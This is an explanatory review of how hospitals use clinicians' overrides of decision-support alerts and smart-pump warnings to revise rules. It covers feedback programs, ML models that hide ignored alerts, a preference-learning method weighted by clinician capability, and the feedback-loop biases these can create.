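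Measuring these rates requires reviewing accepted recommendations as well as overridden ones. Most of the older studies reviewed only overrides, so they could not count how often doctors followed a wrong alert. The sample also has to be large when correct alerts are rare. Park and colleagues reviewed 382 cases and found only 28 relevant alerts, so their figure of 54% could plausibly be from about 36% to 70%. With 14% of sepsis alerts correct, a hospital would have to review roughly 360 alerts to find 50 real cases. It would also need to check some patients the software did not flag to learn about the four the software missed.

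Reviewers should decide what the patient needed before seeing the software's recommendation, so that it doesn't sway them. Asking the caregiver within a day or two would recover reasons missing from the chart. Rehr and colleagues note that interviews might have revealed factors they missed. The hospital should also follow each order for at least 48 hours, which is how Park and colleagues found that most of the acceptances in their sample weren't real.

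None of this shows whether patients are better off. The most reliable way to find out is to decide at random who gets the alerts, then compare everyone in both groups, including the patients whose alerts staff overrode. Leaving those patients out would bring back the problem with TREWS.

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a trial at a Thai hospital in which a machine-learning alert raised the share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. In another sepsis trial, with 598 emergency patients, an alert that also notified a pharmacist cut the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Over the next 28 days, the median patient in the alert group spent 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the other group. The trial tested the alert and the pharmacist together, so the pharmacist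 may account for much of that difference.

A hospital that can't randomize can compare deaths before and after it introduces a system, provided it allows for changes already under way. *Digital innovation in healthcare* did this with records of 718,000 patients at four English hospital groups. The odds of death were 5% to 12% lower after hospitals introduced sepsis screening tools. After adjustment for earlier trends, there was a significant reduction at two of the three groups that had introduced the tools.

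## How hospitals use overrides and comments to revise their systems

At the Boston health system now called Mass General Brigham, an alert warned clinicians when a patient taking digoxin, a heart drug, had low potassium or no recent potassium test. Low potassium makes digoxin more dangerous. Clinicians who overrode the alert typed comments such as "Inappropriate warning as K is 4.3", which is a normal potassium level. Staff investigated and found that the potassium field sometimes held a word instead of a number, such as "hemolyzed" for a damaged blood sample, and that any such word set off the alert. They changed the rule to require a low number, and weekly alerts fell from 977 to 474.

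*Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) describes this case, which includes most of the steps in revising a system by hand. Staff collect the responses, choose an alert to examine, read what people wrote about it and look for the cause. They then change or retire the rule, check the effect and tell the people who complained. This work takes staff time, so hospitals have to decide where to start.

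### Choosing which alerts to review

A hospital may have hundreds or thousands of alerts, but a few of them usually cause most of the interruptions. Nationwide Children's Hospital in Columbus, Ohio, had nearly 170 pop-up alerts for doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. *Reducing Interruptive Alert Burden Using Quality Improvement Methodology* (Chaparro, Hussain and colleagues, 2020) found that 25 of them produced 90% of the pop-ups. At the Mayo Clinic, 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts caused nearly half of the overrides, according to *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*.

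The Columbus team concentrated on its top 25, and pop-ups fell 39%, from 7,250 a week to 4,400. Pop-ups per 1,000 hours that staff were logged in also fell clearly, so the change did not simply reflect less use of the computers.

The team also sorted the alerts by patient and by clinician, and found faults that weren't visible in the totals. One alert had fired several hundred times for a single patient because it would stop only after a nurse completed a particular record, and the doctors who kept seeing it couldn't have known that. A handful of clinicians in one specialty received nearly half of another alert's pop-ups because its advice conflicted with the way they worked. Some alerts went to radiologists and pathologists, who often open patients' charts but may not be able to do what the alert suggests.

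Staff may also override an alert often even when its rule works as written. In April 2023, overrides rose sharply for a Mayo Clinic alert that warned staff when a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. Technical staff found no error in the rule and no recent change to it, so the reviewers had to interview people to find out what was wrong. They learned that the clinic had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks at around that time. At the site with the most overrides, the bedside nurses, many of them new, also thought that checking isolation was the infection-control team's job. The reviewers recommended sending the alert only to that team.

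### What people type when they override an alert

Aaron and colleagues' study began when a student reviewing overrides happened to notice how angry some of the comments were. For each of the 120 rules with at least ten comments, the researchers read a sample of the comments and checked them against patients' charts and the rule's logic. They judged 62 rules broken and another 13 in need of improvement. Together, these made up 27% of all the rules that had fired over almost two years.

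The researchers called a rule broken if it had misfired even once, so some of the 62 may have worked well most of the time. But they did not examine the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments, some of which were probably faulty too.

They also tested whether a hospital could find the faulty rules without reading everything, by ranking the 120 rules in three ways and counting the faulty rules in each top 20.

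| How the rules were ranked | Faulty rules in the top 20 |
|---|---|
| At random (expected) | About 12 |
| By how often people commented | 8 |
| By the share of comments with irritated words or punctuation | 16 |
| By a program trained on comments that a reviewer had labelled | 17 |

The number of comments on a rule was a worse guide than chance to whether the rule was faulty, perhaps because people often use the comment box for routine notes about the patient. Irritated comments were a much better guide. For example, one rule recommended a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, to patients who were already taking one called carvedilol. Comments on it included "He is on beta blocker!" and "you are stupid".

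But the ranking measures how likely a rule is to be faulty, not how dangerous the fault is. One alert reminded clinicians to check blood levels of cyclosporine, an immune-suppressing drug, in patients who used it only as eye drops. The alert provoked a long row of exclamation marks, but fixing it did not significantly change how often it fired. A fault that leads a clinician to give a harmful drug may not annoy anyone if the advice looks reasonable.

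Rubins, McCoy and colleagues (2022), in *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement*, describe how Mass General Brigham and Vanderbilt University Medical Center made it routine to read clinicians' feedback on alerts. Clinicians at both sites could type a comment when they overrode an alert, or click a smiling, neutral or frowning face inside it and explain their rating. The researchers call the study period 30 months, although its dates, January 2019 to June 2022, span 41. In that time the two sites received 623,270 override comments and 6,795 ratings, 2,639 of them with a written explanation. The alerts fired about 47 million times, so there was one override comment for every 76 alerts and one explained rating for every 18,000.

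The ratings with explanations were rarer but more useful, because people who left them knew they were giving feedback. In a sample of 200 comments of both kinds, 19% reported that the alert had fired wrongly and 14% that it had reached the wrong person. Another 22% gave a clinical reason for the override, and 5% were praise. Some clinicians typed instructions such as "please discuss with patient", apparently expecting a colleague to read them, but the comments went only to the software team. A few typed their passwords by mistake, so the hospital now filters these out.

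At Mass General Brigham, the team spends about an hour each working day reading override comments and up to another half hour checking patients' charts. Other hospitals may have few useful comments to read. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that prescribers at two Saudi hospitals typed a reason for fewer than 0.5% of overrides, and that 68% of what they typed was meaningless, such as "Gjgfh". *Why do users override alerts?* used a language model to summarize comments, which could save reading time but would not supply reasons that prescribers left out.

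### Four faults that users reported

Rubins and colleagues describe four cases in which feedback led to a change.

The first fault was in an alert that warned anaesthetists about patients taking monoamine oxidase inhibitors, a group of antidepressants that can interact with drugs used in anaesthesia. Someone on the software team changed the rule to fire for every adult, which made it easier to take a screenshot, and this version went into the live system by accident. Negative ratings arrived within minutes of the clinics opening, well before reports through the help desk. The team fixed the rule within four hours, but by then the alert had appeared in 2,042 patient visits, compared with the usual one or two a day.

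In the second case, the team found the fault through a single override comment. An alert warned anaesthetists that a patient about to have heart bypass surgery had not received a beta blocker in the past 24 hours. A user replied that the patient "already received beta blocker". The drug was carvedilol, which was missing from the alert's list of beta blockers. After the team added it, the alert fired 97% less often. Carvedilol had also caused the fault in the earlier beta-blocker rule, so a hospital that finds a drug missing from one list should check every other rule that uses a similar list.

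The third case concerned eight sepsis alerts. Clinicians complained that their patients did not have sepsis and that they couldn't see why the alerts had fired. The team rewrote the alerts to show the risk factors, vital signs and test results behind each one. The new alerts fired as often as the old ones, but clinicians seemed to like them better. This is the weakest of the four cases, because nobody measured whether clinicians became better at telling real sepsis from false alarms. Chaparro and colleagues note that, in their own redesign, people may be more likely to follow a clearer alert even when it is wrong. The same risk applies here.

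The fourth alert prompted doctors to assign each patient to a "primary team". A user at a community hospital said it wasn't helpful. The software team asked why and learned that the hospital was too small to have such teams. After the hospital's leaders agreed, the software team turned the alert off there and left it on elsewhere.

The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases do not show how often a comment leads to a change. In all four, people were reacting to an alert they could see, but nobody can comment on an alert that should have appeared and didn't. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) found that such failures are particularly hard to detect. A software upgrade, a changed code or an accidentally disabled rule can cause them.

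Hospitals can catch some of these failures by watching for a sudden drop in how often an alert fires. That doesn't work for a rule that has been wrong from the start. The Columbus team checked who received each alert, without waiting for complaints, and found several that had never been set up to reach certain groups, such as fellows (doctors training in a specialty).

### Feedback links and replies

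More hospitals are putting feedback links inside their alerts. *Innovating to Improve Hospitalist Feedback on Clinical Decision Support Alerts*, by Antonescu, Goodman and colleagues, describes a health system that first added a five-question survey to seven high-priority alerts. The survey drew 72 responses between late July and October 2024. The health system then switched to a simpler tool from its software supplier on about 400 alerts, and had received 1,956 responses by 28 March 2025.

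Antonescu and colleagues conclude that the links greatly increased the amount of feedback, but most of the increase came from adding links to more alerts. The first seven alerts drew about ten responses each in less than three months, while the later 400 drew about five each in nearly six months. The first seven were chosen for their importance, so their higher response rate doesn't show that the survey was the better tool.

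Ratings were mostly between 1.4 and 2.2 out of 5, and 43% of responses had no rating. The team found a faulty new alert soon after its release because unrated responses suddenly increased. A single click without an explanation is almost useless, as Rubins and colleagues also found, but a sudden increase in such clicks can show that something has just gone wrong.

The low ratings probably exaggerate how much people dislike the alerts, since annoyed people have more reason to click. The design of the link may also affect the ratings. Columbus used a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down so that staff would not think the hospital wanted only complaints, and 30% of its 127 responses were positive.

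Replying to clinicians seems to improve their feedback. At Indiana University Health, a group of 16 hospitals, clinicians used to complain about alerts in general or say nothing, because they didn't expect anyone to act. Jason Schaffer, a doctor who helps run its software, told Relias Media's *Hospital Sharply Reduces CDS Alerts to Address Clinician Concerns* that they now report specific alerts. In Columbus, some clinicians who received replies were glad someone had listened, and several left feedback on further alerts. This evidence is anecdotal, but replying takes little effort.

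### Smart infusion pumps

Nurses override warnings on smart infusion pumps, which deliver drugs or fluids at a set rate, usually into a vein. The hospital loads each pump with a drug library, a list of drugs with their standard concentrations and dose limits. The pump warns the nurse when she programs a dose outside these limits, and some pumps also warn her when she changes the rate by more than a set percentage. She can override a soft limit by confirming the dose, but to get past a hard limit she has to change the dose or switch to "basic mode", which runs the pump without the library or its limits.

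*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions from 2014 to 2020. Nurses used the pumps' drug library for 96% of infusions. The researchers work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps.

| Type of warning | Warnings per 100 library infusions | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 2.5 | None, by design |
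| Soft limit | 10.6 | 92.9% |
| Large change of rate | 20.3 | 97.8% |

Warnings about rate changes were the most common and the most often overridden. Many probably appeared when a nurse was deliberately adjusting a dose in response to the patient's condition, so it makes sense to check whether the limits that trigger them are too tight.

Although the overall override rate was 96.4%, nurses changed the pump's settings after about 136,000 soft-limit and rate-change warnings that they could have overridden. A hospital that looked only at the override rate might have turned those warnings off. The data can't show how many of the original settings would have harmed anyone.

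The study counts every reprogrammed infusion as a "good catch", and 68% of its good catches came from hard limits. That figure calls for some caution because it includes every attempt to exceed a hard limit, possibly even those where the nurse then switched to basic mode and gave the same dose.

Overrides can show that the limits in a pump's drug library don't suit the patients. Suppose a library sets a soft limit of 10 units an hour for insulin, and nurses on one ward override it every day to give 12 units to patients who need that much. Raising the limit to 15 would end those warnings, but would also remove the warning for a nurse who means to enter 1.2 and types 12. Raising it only on that ward would keep the warning on other wards.

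Hospitals can learn just as much from infusions run in basic mode, although these produce no warnings to override. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* found that nurses bypassed the library for 11–16% of infusions in newborns. When the researchers asked why, they learned that the library lacked many of the fluids the nurses were using, a problem that a manager who saw only the percentages might have tried to fix with more training. The hospital began adding the missing fluids.

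*The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System*, a review, describes a similar effort in which pharmacists and nurses received immediate reports of infusions programmed outside the pumps' drug library. All six intensive care units with these reports reached 100% use of the library, while other departments bypassed it 34% of the time. Staff investigated the bypasses, found that some limits were too strict, and changed them.

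Before changing a limit, a hospital can check which past errors the new one would catch. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* describes a test of proposed limits for a neonatal intensive care unit that had not yet started using its pumps. The test cases came from the hospital's own reports of medication errors. The same test would work for later changes, and would help show whether a limit that nurses find annoying also prevents serious errors.

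### Fewer alerts and safer care

Indiana University Health cut its alerts faster than any other hospital group described here. Its alerts had reached 2.5 million a month in May 2017, partly because the organization tended to add a new alert after each accident. It removed more than 100 rules in eight months, and the monthly total fell below 800,000. Schaffer said the safety teams saw no significant increase in harmful events.

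That is reassuring about the removals as a whole but is weaker evidence about any one of them, because the hospitals removed as many as 30 rules at a time and could not measure the effect of each. If one of those rules had been preventing two serious reactions a year, the extra reactions would be hard to notice among the safety reports from 16 hospitals.

The share of alerts that clinicians ignored also fell, from more than 90% to about 75%. This could happen even if nobody paid more attention, because removing alerts that clinicians always ignore lowers the share ignored among the rest. The number of alerts they act on is a better measure. On these rough figures, clinicians acted on at most 250,000 alerts a month before the change and at most 200,000 after it, so there is no sign that they were catching more problems.

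The results at Children's Healthcare of Atlanta were more encouraging. *A Discount Approach to Reducing Nursing Alert Burden* (2024) reports that nurses saw 532,265 pop-ups in the first half of 2022 and acted on 7.9% of them. In the second half, after the hospital redesigned several common alerts, they saw 308,846 and acted on 16.0%. The number they acted on rose from about 42,000 to 49,000 while total pop-ups fell by 42%, so the redesign seems to have done more than remove pop-ups that nurses were already ignoring. However, acting on an alert doesn't always help the patient, and one of the researchers co-founded a company that analyses alerts.

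A hospital can also measure whatever the alert was supposed to improve. Columbus turned off a pop-up that reminded clinicians to review patients' tobacco history, and they reviewed it just as often as before, so the alert had apparently been useless. When the hospital made a different alert less persistent, the share of admission orders signed within 24 hours fell slightly, so that alert may have been doing some good.

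Rare alerts need separate treatment. Suppose an alert about a dangerous drug combination appears 100 times a year and clinicians rightly follow it once. Its override rate is 99%, so ranking alerts by override rate would put it near the top of the list for removal. But at ten seconds each, the 100 alerts take about 17 minutes of staff time a year, which is well worth it to prevent a serious reaction. Ranking by volume would leave the alert in place.

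Incentives can also push reviewers towards the most frequent alerts. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest at Vanderbilt called Clickbusters, in which staff earned points for reviewing and improving alerts, with more points for alerts that fired often or had complicated rules. The leaders won a trophy. The 24 participants examined 84 alerts, modified 42 and turned off 10, which cut the weekly number of alerts by about 15%. More than half of that reduction came from turning off a single alert about managing chronic illness. Participants left 32 alerts unchanged, so they weren't simply deleting alerts for points, but the scoring was based on how much an alert bothered people and not on how much harm it could prevent.

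### Who should approve a change, and how to reverse it

A hospital may collect plenty of feedback and still change very little. Staff at Mass General Brigham, which includes Brigham and Women's Hospital, read override comments every working day. According to *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, the software team at Brigham and Women's meets monthly to review alerts that clinicians rarely accept, usually 1% of the time or less. The team takes some of these alerts back to the committees that approved them, but the committees are often reluctant to retire them. Each month, the hospital retires at most two of its thousands of alerts.

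Their caution is understandable. If a patient is harmed after a committee removes an alert, people will ask why it did so, whereas keeping the alert takes thousands of clinicians a few seconds at a time. Staff at the Brigham also worried that the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, might cite them. But a committee that can effectively veto the removal of its own alerts will tend to keep too many.

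It is better to give each alert a named owner who can approve simple corrections, such as adding carvedilol to a list. The Mayo Clinic's reviewers also concluded that alerts need an owner after launch. Retiring an alert or loosening a pump's dose limit should require agreement from someone who understands the danger and from people who receive the warning. For breast cancer screening, McCoy and colleagues would likewise combine a specialist's advice with the views of the primary care clinicians who usually order the tests. The committee that asked for the alert should explain why it exists, but a separate group should make the final decision.

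Hospitals should also involve compliance staff, since about half of the interruptions in the Mayo Clinic study came from alerts with a regulatory purpose. The staff can say whether a regulation requires the pop-up itself or only the task it is meant to prompt.

Approval can be quick. In Atlanta, one nurse who specialized in clinical software led the work, took each proposal to the alert's owners and tested the new designs with nurses on the wards. The main round of changes took about 74 hours of staff time over three months, including meetings. The researchers estimate that these changes saved nurses 83 hours a month, assuming each pop-up takes eight seconds.

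Reversing a change is easiest if the hospital prepares for it. McCoy and colleagues recommend making only one or a few changes at a time and keeping the earlier version. A hospital that removes 30 rules at once may not know which one to restore. A hospital can also try the change for a short period or with a small group first. On the day of release, someone should check that the new version has reached the live system, and then watch how it performs. It also helps to decide in advance what result would lead the hospital to restore the old version, such as a certain fall in the share of admission orders signed on time.

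Staff also need a way to spot unapproved changes, like the edit that made the antidepressant alert fire for every adult. Mass General Brigham and Vanderbilt send their software teams a daily email highlighting changes to the text and logic of their alerts.

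## How software is trained on overrides

Hospitals can also train a model on overrides, so that the software changes what it shows without anyone reading comments or editing rules. A model can find patterns in more responses than reviewers have time to read. But it learns what caregivers did, which is sometimes different from what they should have done.

### Hiding alerts that people ignore

The simplest kind of model predicts which alerts a clinician will ignore or refuse, so that the software can hide them. *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* (Chen, Chokshi and colleagues, 2020) describes how a New York hospital system did this with reminders about the shingles vaccine. Clinicians had responded in some way to 16% of the reminders and ordered the vaccine after 5%. Each day, the model scored the next day's appointments, relying most heavily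 on how the clinician had responded to earlier reminders. The software then hid the reminder for the appointments with the lowest scores. In a test on past data, clinicians had ignored 99.8% of the reminders that the model would have hidden.

In a six-week pilot, the hospital turned the model on and off in alternate weeks. Clinicians saw an average of 3,541 reminders a week with the model on and 6,124 with it off. Vaccine orders averaged 326 a week with it on and 331 with it off. These results are encouraging, but with only three weeks in each condition, the pilot could have missed a drop in orders of perhaps 10%.

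The researchers counted a reminder as useful if the clinician interacted with it or ordered the vaccine. By that standard, a reminder about an eligible patient is useless if the clinician is too busy to look at it. Clinicians' response rates ranged from 0% to 92%, so patients whose clinicians ignored every reminder were especially likely to lose their reminders, though they needed the vaccine just as much.

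Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue*, trained a similar model on 6,453 prescriptions at a Taiwanese hospital that had set off alerts from a system that compares drugs with diagnoses. Given one alert that a doctor accepted and one that a doctor refused, the model could tell which was which 94% of the time. The researchers suggest that the software email doctors a weekly list of the alerts they are likely to refuse, instead of interrupting them with each one. But the model recognized only 87% of the alerts that doctors accepted, so it would have withheld about one in eight of them.

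The doctor's identity was one of the model's inputs, so the same unsafe prescription could trigger an alert for one patient but not for another, depending on who wrote it. Doctors who override the most alerts would get the fewest, whether they override them carefully or out of habit.

Few hospitals have used models of this kind for drug alerts. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) found ten studies of AI for this purpose, only two of which predicted how users would respond. One was the Taiwanese study. The other used almost 3.5 million alerts from a US medical centre, and its best model could hide 54% of them while keeping at least 99% of those that users acted on. Hiding up to 1% of the alerts that users acted on could mean losing about 3,000 a year at that hospital, and the effect on patients would depend on which alerts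 were hidden.

Neither model went into use. Hospitals adopted only two of the systems in the review, and both predicted prescribing errors rather than doctors' responses. At an Israeli hospital, 43% of alerts from one of these systems led to a change in treatment, compared with 5% from the older system. None of the ten studies tested its model at another hospital.

Overrides can be especially poor training data for the alerts that matter most. In the Korean emergency department described earlier, a model that predicted the doctors' responses perfectly would hide more than half of the relevant alerts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports that the doctors' inappropriate responses involved appropriate alerts almost twice as often as inappropriate alerts. A recent study, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, similarly warns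 that relying on user responses "may perpetuate suboptimal clinical decisions".

A model can instead suggest changes for people to approve. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center trained one on responses to nearly 3 million alerts, according to the center's *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (2024). It suggested, for example, leaving hospice patients out of breast cancer screening reminders. Of its 1,727 suggestions, 76 matched changes that staff later made by hand, and interviews with clinicians supported another 20. Together, these 96 would have removed 9.3% of the alerts. Some of the other 1,631 may have been good too, but with so few confirmed, applying every suggestion automatically would be unwise.

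Another option is to hide advice that is probably wrong, whether or not anyone would refuse it. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* tests a second model that does this. However, the test used simulated clinicians who followed simple rules, such as always accepting the AI's prediction for elderly patients.

### Learning what to recommend

Singh and colleagues have the more ambitious aim of learning from overrides what the software should recommend. They adapt reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for training language models in which people compare two answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. A clinician who rejects a recommended drug and refers the patient to a specialist instead has also compared two options. She knows more about medicine than most people who rate chatbot answers, and the patient's later health gives some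 evidence of whether she was right.

Their method starts with the response record described earlier and represents each item with a symbol. One of their examples concerns SGLT2 inhibitors, drugs that reduce the risk of being hospitalized for heart failure.

| Symbol | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | The patient's state | A 67-year-old with heart failure |
| *r* | The recommendation | Start an SGLT2 inhibitor |
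| *δ* | The response: accept, modify or reject | Reject |
| *a* | The action taken | Refer to a cardiologist |
| *k* | The clinician | A nurse practitioner two years out of training |
| *c* | The clinic's context, such as how insurers pay it | Payment for each visit |
| *o* | The outcome after a set time | Whether the patient goes into hospital within 90 days |

A modification gives more information than a rejection. When the nurse in the earlier example gave five units of insulin instead of eight, she showed that the drug was right, that the dose was too high, and roughly by how much.

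The same response can have very different causes, so they divide overrides into five types, each with its own remedy.

| Type | Why the clinician overrides | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Context | She knows something that the record lacks | The information the software has about patients |
| Judgement | She has the same facts and disagrees | The estimate of which treatment is better |
| Workflow | She agrees but has no time, staff or equipment | Nothing, and the response stays out of the training data |
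| Protocol | A clinic rule requires something else | The software's information about the clinic's rules |
| Capability | She lacks the skill or confidence to do it | The estimate of her capability, and the help she gets |

Clinicians don't label their overrides this way, so another model has to infer the type. It would use what the clinician did instead, her past overrides, what her colleagues did with similar patients, and any reason she gave. A referral to a cardiologist could come from a lack of confidence or from a clinic rule that a cardiologist must approve the drug. The model would therefore give each type a probability rather than choosing one.

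### The preference formula

The central formula gives the probability that a clinician prefers her own alternative, *a′*, to the recommendation, *r*:

P(*a′* preferred to *r*) = σ( β(κ) × [R(*s*, *a′*, *c*) − R(*s*, *r*, *c*)] )

R is the value of taking an action for a patient in state *s* and context *c*, so the expression in square brackets is the alternative's advantage over the recommendation. Nobody can observe R directly, so a "reward model" estimates it from the responses. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% when the two options are equally good and approaches 100% as the alternative's advantage grows. Statisticians have long used this method of turning comparisons into scores, called the Bradley–Terry model.

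The new part is κ, the clinician's capability, which ranges from 0 to 1. Each clinician has a separate κ for each area of medicine, and it can change as she gains experience. The formula sets β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ, where β₀ and β₁ are positive numbers that the developers choose. When β is larger, the formula gives the clinician a higher probability of choosing the better option.

For example, suppose β₀ is 0.2 and β₁ is 0.8, so β is 0.2 for a complete novice and 1 for a full expert. If the alternative is better by 2 units, the expert chooses it with probability σ(2), or 88%, and the novice with probability σ(0.4), or 60%. A matching formula for acceptances compares the recommendation with what the clinician would have done without it.

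Singh and colleagues define the value of an action to include economic as well as clinical value. Including the clinic's context in R therefore means that two patients with the same illness could get different recommendations because their clinics have different payment contracts. They argue that a clinic whose pay depends on results has a reason to treat patients early, while one that earns money from each visit has a reason to refer them elsewhere. If so, payment helps explain why clinicians override recommendations, but that doesn't mean it should affect which treatment counts as best. A safer design would use payment information only to interpret clinicians' responses.

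### Suppression bias

Suppression bias occurs when software learns to withhold correct but difficult recommendations because inexperienced users refuse them. Suppose the SGLT2 inhibitor is the right choice for a group of patients, and clinicians respond to the recommendation 100 times. Novices refuse it in 56 of their 70 responses because they have never started anyone on the drug, while experts refuse it in 3 of their 30.

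| | Responses | Refusals | Weight | Weighted responses | Weighted refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 70 | 56 | 0.2 | 14 | 11.2 |
| Experts | 30 | 3 | 1 | 30 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 59 | | 44 | 14.2 |

Without weights, 59% of responses are refusals, and a simple model would learn that referring the patient is better. Weighting the responses lowers the share of refusals to 32% and makes the drug appear to be the better option.

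Weighting works only if the weights are about right and there are enough experts. A novice weight above 0.57 would again produce a majority of refusals. Refusals would also be in the majority at a weight of 0.2 if novices gave seven responses for every one from an expert.

Singh and colleagues also use β(κ) for two purposes. In the preference formula it is a temperature, the statistical term for a parameter that sets how random a clinician's choices are. They also use it as a weight during training, to set how much her responses count. But the novices in this example refuse 80% of the time, and the formula can never give a refusal rate above 50% for a recommendation that really is better, so the novices are not choosing at random. Weighting reduces their influence but doesn't explain why they refuse.

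Using β both ways would also give a novice's response roughly one twenty-fifth of an expert's influence on the estimate, instead of the one-fifth that the weights imply. It would be clearer to use separate numbers for the two purposes and to add a term for reluctance to try an unfamiliar treatment.

### Estimating capability from agreement

The software has to estimate the value of each treatment and the capability of each clinician from the same responses. It does this by alternating between two steps:

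1. Keep the treatment values fixed and estimate each clinician's capability from how well those values predict her responses.
2. Keep the capabilities fixed and re-estimate the treatment values, giving more weight to capable clinicians.

The software then repeats both steps. Under the proposed schedule, it would update capability weekly and treatment values monthly, and re-estimate everything together quarterly.

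The problem is in the first step. In the paper's words, "High prediction accuracy implies high κ", so clinicians look capable when they do what the model predicts and incompetent when they disagree. Suppose nine doctors accept a recommendation and a specialist refuses it because she knows it harms this kind of patient. Her refusal is 10% of the responses, but if the software gives her a weight of 0.2 and the others a weight of 1, it counts for only about 2% and has even less effect on the model. A clinician who accepts nearly everything without thinking is easy to predict and may get a high score.

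The same step could make suppression bias worse. If the software starts by weighting everyone equally, refusals make up 59% of responses in the example above, so it estimates that referral is better. It then predicts refusals, which matches 80% of the novices' responses but only 10% of the experts'. This makes the novices look more capable than the experts. If the two groups' weights were swapped, the weighted share of refusals would rise from 59% to 74%.

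The proposed method has some protection against this. It would base its first estimates of clinicians' capability on their credentials, experience and specialty. It also measures capability across an entire clinical area, such as heart failure, so experts could gain credit from other recommendations. But it would weight overrides equally for the first four to eight weeks and then let new data rapidly revise the capability estimates. Whether the method corrects or entrenches suppression bias may depend on how much influence the credentials keep.

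Singh and colleagues recognize that the procedure is circular, so they propose checking it against patients' outcomes. After training, developers would test the model on cases they had held back. If the treatments it ranks higher are associated with worse outcomes, they would reject the model and start again, relying more on what they already know about clinicians' capability. This check is sensible because the model could otherwise simply reproduce whatever most clinicians happen to believe.

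But outcomes are hard to interpret. As in the insulin example earlier, patients whose caregivers override the advice may already have been sicker. Singh and colleagues say developers would need statistical methods that adjust for such differences, but they don't work out the details. Outcome data are also lost when patients change insurers or get care elsewhere, and records capture a hospital stay much better than a slow loss of strength. Even a reliable check might show only that the model did worse overall, not which doctors were right to disagree with it.

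Experts may also share a mistaken habit or treat some groups of patients unfairly, and giving experts more weight would strengthen those patterns in the model. The paper acknowledges both risks and says developers would need to add fairness limits before using the method at scale.

Clinicians may also change their behaviour once they know how the score works. The proposal includes a dashboard that shows supervisors each clinician's estimated capability. If refusing advice can lower that score, a junior nurse has a reason to accept advice she doubts, and her acceptance becomes training data.

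The paper reports no validation, though its authors say they will report tests separately. They work for a company, Altitude, and developed the method while working on a live platform at clinics whose pay depends on results. They also argue that a platform that records overrides from the start gains a lasting advantage, so they have a commercial interest in the idea. They estimate, as an illustration, that a clinician with 200 chronically ill patients would respond to 400 to 600 recommendations a week. That is one every four to six minutes in a 40-hour week, which leaves little time for the careful judgements the method needs.

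### Advice that disappears

Once the software stops showing a recommendation, nobody can accept it, so the model gets no evidence that dropping it was a mistake. In the heart-failure example, even if the clinic trained its novices and they became willing to start the drug, the model would receive no data showing the change.

Singh and colleagues call this the "no-self-correction problem". They imagine an organization that has taught its clinicians to refer few patients to cardiologists. The clinicians override advice to refer, so the software gives that advice less often, and the few patients who need a cardiologist go unnoticed. The usual measures look good because the override rate is low, the treatment values are consistent, and the capability estimates have settled. When the patients get worse, nothing in the record connects their decline to the missing advice.

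The vaccine model has the same weakness. Chen and colleagues note that clinicians' responses to hidden reminders "cannot be measured", yet they retrain the model every day. If hidden reminders were recorded as ignored, the model would become more likely to hide later ones. If the hospital left them out of the data, the model would learn only from the reminders it still showed. The pilot had some protection because the software never hid the reminder at a patient's first primary care visit or at walk-in appointments.

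Muting alerts even temporarily can hide useful warnings. Many hospitals let staff mute an alert for some hours after a false alarm. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, simulated this with a sepsis model running in shadow mode at three Boston-area hospitals. They measured how well its scores separated patients who would develop sepsis within eight hours from those who would not, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.62 without muting and 0.53 when each alert muted it for the next eight hours. The researchers think that patients who later developed sepsis often had early false alarms, which then hid the useful ones. But they muted the model after every alert, so muting it only after alerts that a clinician had judged false might do less damage.

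### When a successful warning looks like a false alarm

When staff act on a warning in time to prevent the predicted harm, the model can look wrong, and retraining it on such cases can make it worse. In an example from *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, a model predicts a dangerous fall in a patient's blood pressure, staff give fluids and a steroid, and the pressure stays up. Retraining on records like this one teaches the model that such patients are safe.

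The predictions can then swing back and forth. Suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk of an adverse event without treatment and a 15% risk with it, and doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is above 30%. The first model predicts 40% for them, so doctors treat them, and 15% have the event. The second model is trained on those records and predicts 15%, so doctors stop treating them and the rate returns to 40%. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) shows mathematically that such updating can cause wide swings. Updating can also make a better model appear to perform worse than the one it replaces, so a hospital might reject the better model.

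Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, 2022) simulated the effect with real intensive care records. They divided the records into ten periods and trained a model on one period to predict deaths. In the next period, they changed some of the correctly predicted deaths to survivals, as if staff had acted on the warnings and saved the patients. Then they retrained the model and repeated the process.

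In their mildest scenario, the researchers set the model to catch 90% of deaths and assumed that staff prevented 5% of the deaths it correctly predicted. After one retraining, the share of survivors it wrongly flagged rose from 56% to 73%. Prevented deaths may not explain the whole increase, because the simulation also assumed that staff neglected some patients with low scores, and that 1% of those correctly called low-risk died as a result.

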